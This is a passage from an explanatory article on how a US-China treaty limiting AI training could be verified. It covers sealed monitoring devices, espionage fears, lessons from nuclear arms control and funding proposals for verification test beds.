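Monitoring devices built into American chips may also become less useful, because they would cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own, though he thinks China is many years behind. Network taps would suit a treaty better because they can work with chips from either country.

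### What Washington would have to give up

An American president would have similar reasons to refuse Chinese equipment. In November 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, on national security grounds. A device that China had helped design would be much harder to accept inside a data centre training America's best model. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so the United States also has more to lose if a device leaks.

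Some critics object even to a treaty that both sides would keep. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues that China benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Verification could partly answer this objection by showing that China had slowed down too, but a limit that both states obeyed would still favour the one behind. If American developers reached the limit today and Chinese developers were a year behind, the American lead would be gone in a year. The Trump administration wants to keep that lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations.

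The institute also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that a treaty can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, and the rivalry as a contest over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty on algorithms, which nobody can count, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity, which are among the inputs the institute lists.

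American critics would also expect China to cheat. They could cite the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the large number of chips smuggled into China, although a company that evades American export law has not broken a treaty its government signed. A better reason for concern is that an early treaty would depend heavily on whistleblowers to expose hidden sites. An engineer at a secret American project could go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a court. A Chinese engineer would have fewer places to go and face a greater risk of punishment, so the treaty might expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating.

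### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In his August 2026 War on the Rocks essay on the lessons of arms control, Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, argues that espionage and cheating are parts of one problem, in which reducing the fear of one can increase the fear of the other.

In his account, a state that fears espionage restricts what the monitors can see. The other state is then less sure that its rival is complying. Better analysis can extract more evidence from the limited data, but also more secrets, so the inspected state becomes even more cautious. Politicians and officials who oppose the agreement point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter monitoring, which would expose more secrets and renew the fear of espionage.

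In her history of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher found that someone has to judge how much risk to accept before calling verification adequate, and that the quality of the instruments does not settle this. During the test-ban debates, some people worried that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the digging. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be in practice.

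Opponents of an AI treaty could raise many similar objections. They could ask how small a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley accepts that some questions would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to kill the treaty, presented as engineering requirements. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can always block one.

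### Testing the argument on a one-bit verdict

Sealed devices are meant to break this cycle at its first step. If each state sees only the result of an agreed computation, as the legal and security publication Lawfare proposes, closer monitoring need not reveal more information.

The designs answer Daley's argument quite well at a declared site. One combined verdict a day reveals at most 365 bits a year, however many checks it covers. Increasing the checks at the example site from 300 a day to 3,000 would cut the illicit work that could escape notice from about 1% of a day's total to 0.1%, and the verifier would still receive one bit a day. Increasing the checks from 378 a year to about 870 would cut the chance of missing a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP from 5% to 0.1%, so if opponents objected to the 5% chance, the states could meet a much stricter standard with some extra computing.

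This assumes that only the verdict gets out and that the device has inspected all the work. Extra checks don't help find chips in an undeclared building, so opponents would shift their objections to hidden sites. The states could respond only with more inventories, visits and interviews, none of which can be limited to revealing one bit. An inspector who walks through a military data centre to confirm that it holds no undeclared chips will learn how large it is. Daley's argument therefore still applies almost unchanged to hidden sites.

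If a check failed, the prover would have to either reveal further details or leave its rival suspicious. At a site with two innocent mismatches a week, this would be a routine problem.

A verdict alone is also weak public evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites. A government accusing its rival of secret training would have only a signed verdict of "above", which the rival could blame on a faulty device. A government also could not reassure sceptical legislators by showing them the evidence behind a verdict of "below". The legislators would have to trust engineers who said the device worked, even though other engineers think a state could probably break into it.

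Daley suggests ways to slow the cycle but doesn't claim they would stop it. One is to let the inspected state check on its monitor, which he calls filterability. Cankaya's gateway is meant to allow this by giving the prover a copy of every hash. Daley also wants a panel trusted by both states to attack the system and publish how likely it is to fail, while keeping the methods secret so that cheats can't use them.

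He would begin joint testing before the two governments commit to treaty positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. The group shows that technical work can come before political agreement, but its work did not settle doubts about verification. Those doubts were among the opponents' main arguments when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

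### Proposals, pilots and money

The most detailed plan for developing verification in the United States comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The institute is not sure that slowing such research would be wise, but wants the government to have the option.

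| Proposal | Who would run or pay for it |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build and deploy prototypes | The federal AI testing centre, CAISI, together with industry |
| Hardware test beds open to government, companies and non-profits | The consortium |
| Prize competitions | Philanthropists, with CAISI in charge |
| A fully verifiable data centre | The consortium |
| Longer-term research programmes | The government research agencies DARPA and NSF |
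| Ways to monitor foreign computing without the other state's cooperation | Intelligence agencies |

None of these appears to have been funded or begun. CAISI would need far more money. The institute recommends giving it at least $84 million a year, and Lee and Hedlin put its current budget at $15 million. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has nearly $90 million.

The work already under way is smaller. Britain's ARIA has paid for designs and a software prototype. Google and its partners have tested a commercial model in an enclave. Lucid has raised private money, and Amodo is building its one-rack pilot. The Future of Life Institute convened a workshop in 2026, but building and attacking hardware still requires a budget. None of these projects has tested a complete system against a state attacker.

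China would also have trouble trusting the American plan. The Institute for Progress report recommends that Washington use its new dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, but it also recommends tighter chip controls and a longer American lead. A consortium of American officials and companies could develop good components, but China would have to examine them from the beginning or build its own versions.

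### Before a treaty or after

The main argument for starting now is that the work would take years. If the flexHEG researchers are right that deployment would take two to four years, and the computing power used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, a government that waited for a crisis before starting would get its devices only after training runs had grown 16 to 256 times larger. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress. Even if it takes them several years longer, a project that began after they succeeded would probably be too late to influence what happened next.

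Having verification tools ready might also lead to better policy. The institute fears that a frightened public could demand crude measures, such as a ban on AI data centres, which has already been proposed. Amodo, which would benefit from more spending on its products, argues that verification would let both states slow development without naively trusting each other. A government might accept a limit it would otherwise reject if it knew it could check the other side's compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with intermediate-range missiles once they had agreed on inspections.

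Engineers who start before a treaty exists have to guess what it will say. A device built to count training FLOP would be of little use if the states decided to restrict how models are used. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing while they answer, without another training run. The safest components to build early are those that would be useful under many possible rules, such as network taps and software that makes computations exactly repeatable. Processors that enforce one particular threshold are more likely to be obsolete by the time they are ready.

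A second objection is that somebody will use the equipment even if no treaty follows. A government with a reliable way to inspect AI workloads could use it to watch its own citizens or to impose new conditions on chip exports. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to avoid creating "a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". A test bed is fairly safe by this standard, because it gives nobody power over a working data centre. Requiring the devices on every exported chip would be much riskier, and would confirm the Cyberspace Administration's suspicions from 2025.

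Some researchers recommend a less ambitious start. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. Neither country needs a sealed device if each improves safety at home without making its efforts conditional on the other's. The proposal is much closer to what the governments have agreed, and it could reduce accidents that both want to avoid. It would not help with a limit that either state would keep only if it were sure the other was keeping it too.

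*Verification for International AI Governance* allows for both courses, since it expects some agreements to work with existing hardware and others to need major investment first. Parallel safety work would not prevent the two states from testing devices together. They could start with a small, openly published model such as Open-1B, as Britain and Norway started with cobalt instead of plutonium. Because the machine would contain no secrets, Chinese and American engineers could both try to break it. Each government would still have to decide whether to let its engineers use their best attacks, because the other side could then repair weaknesses that the government's own spies might later want to exploit.
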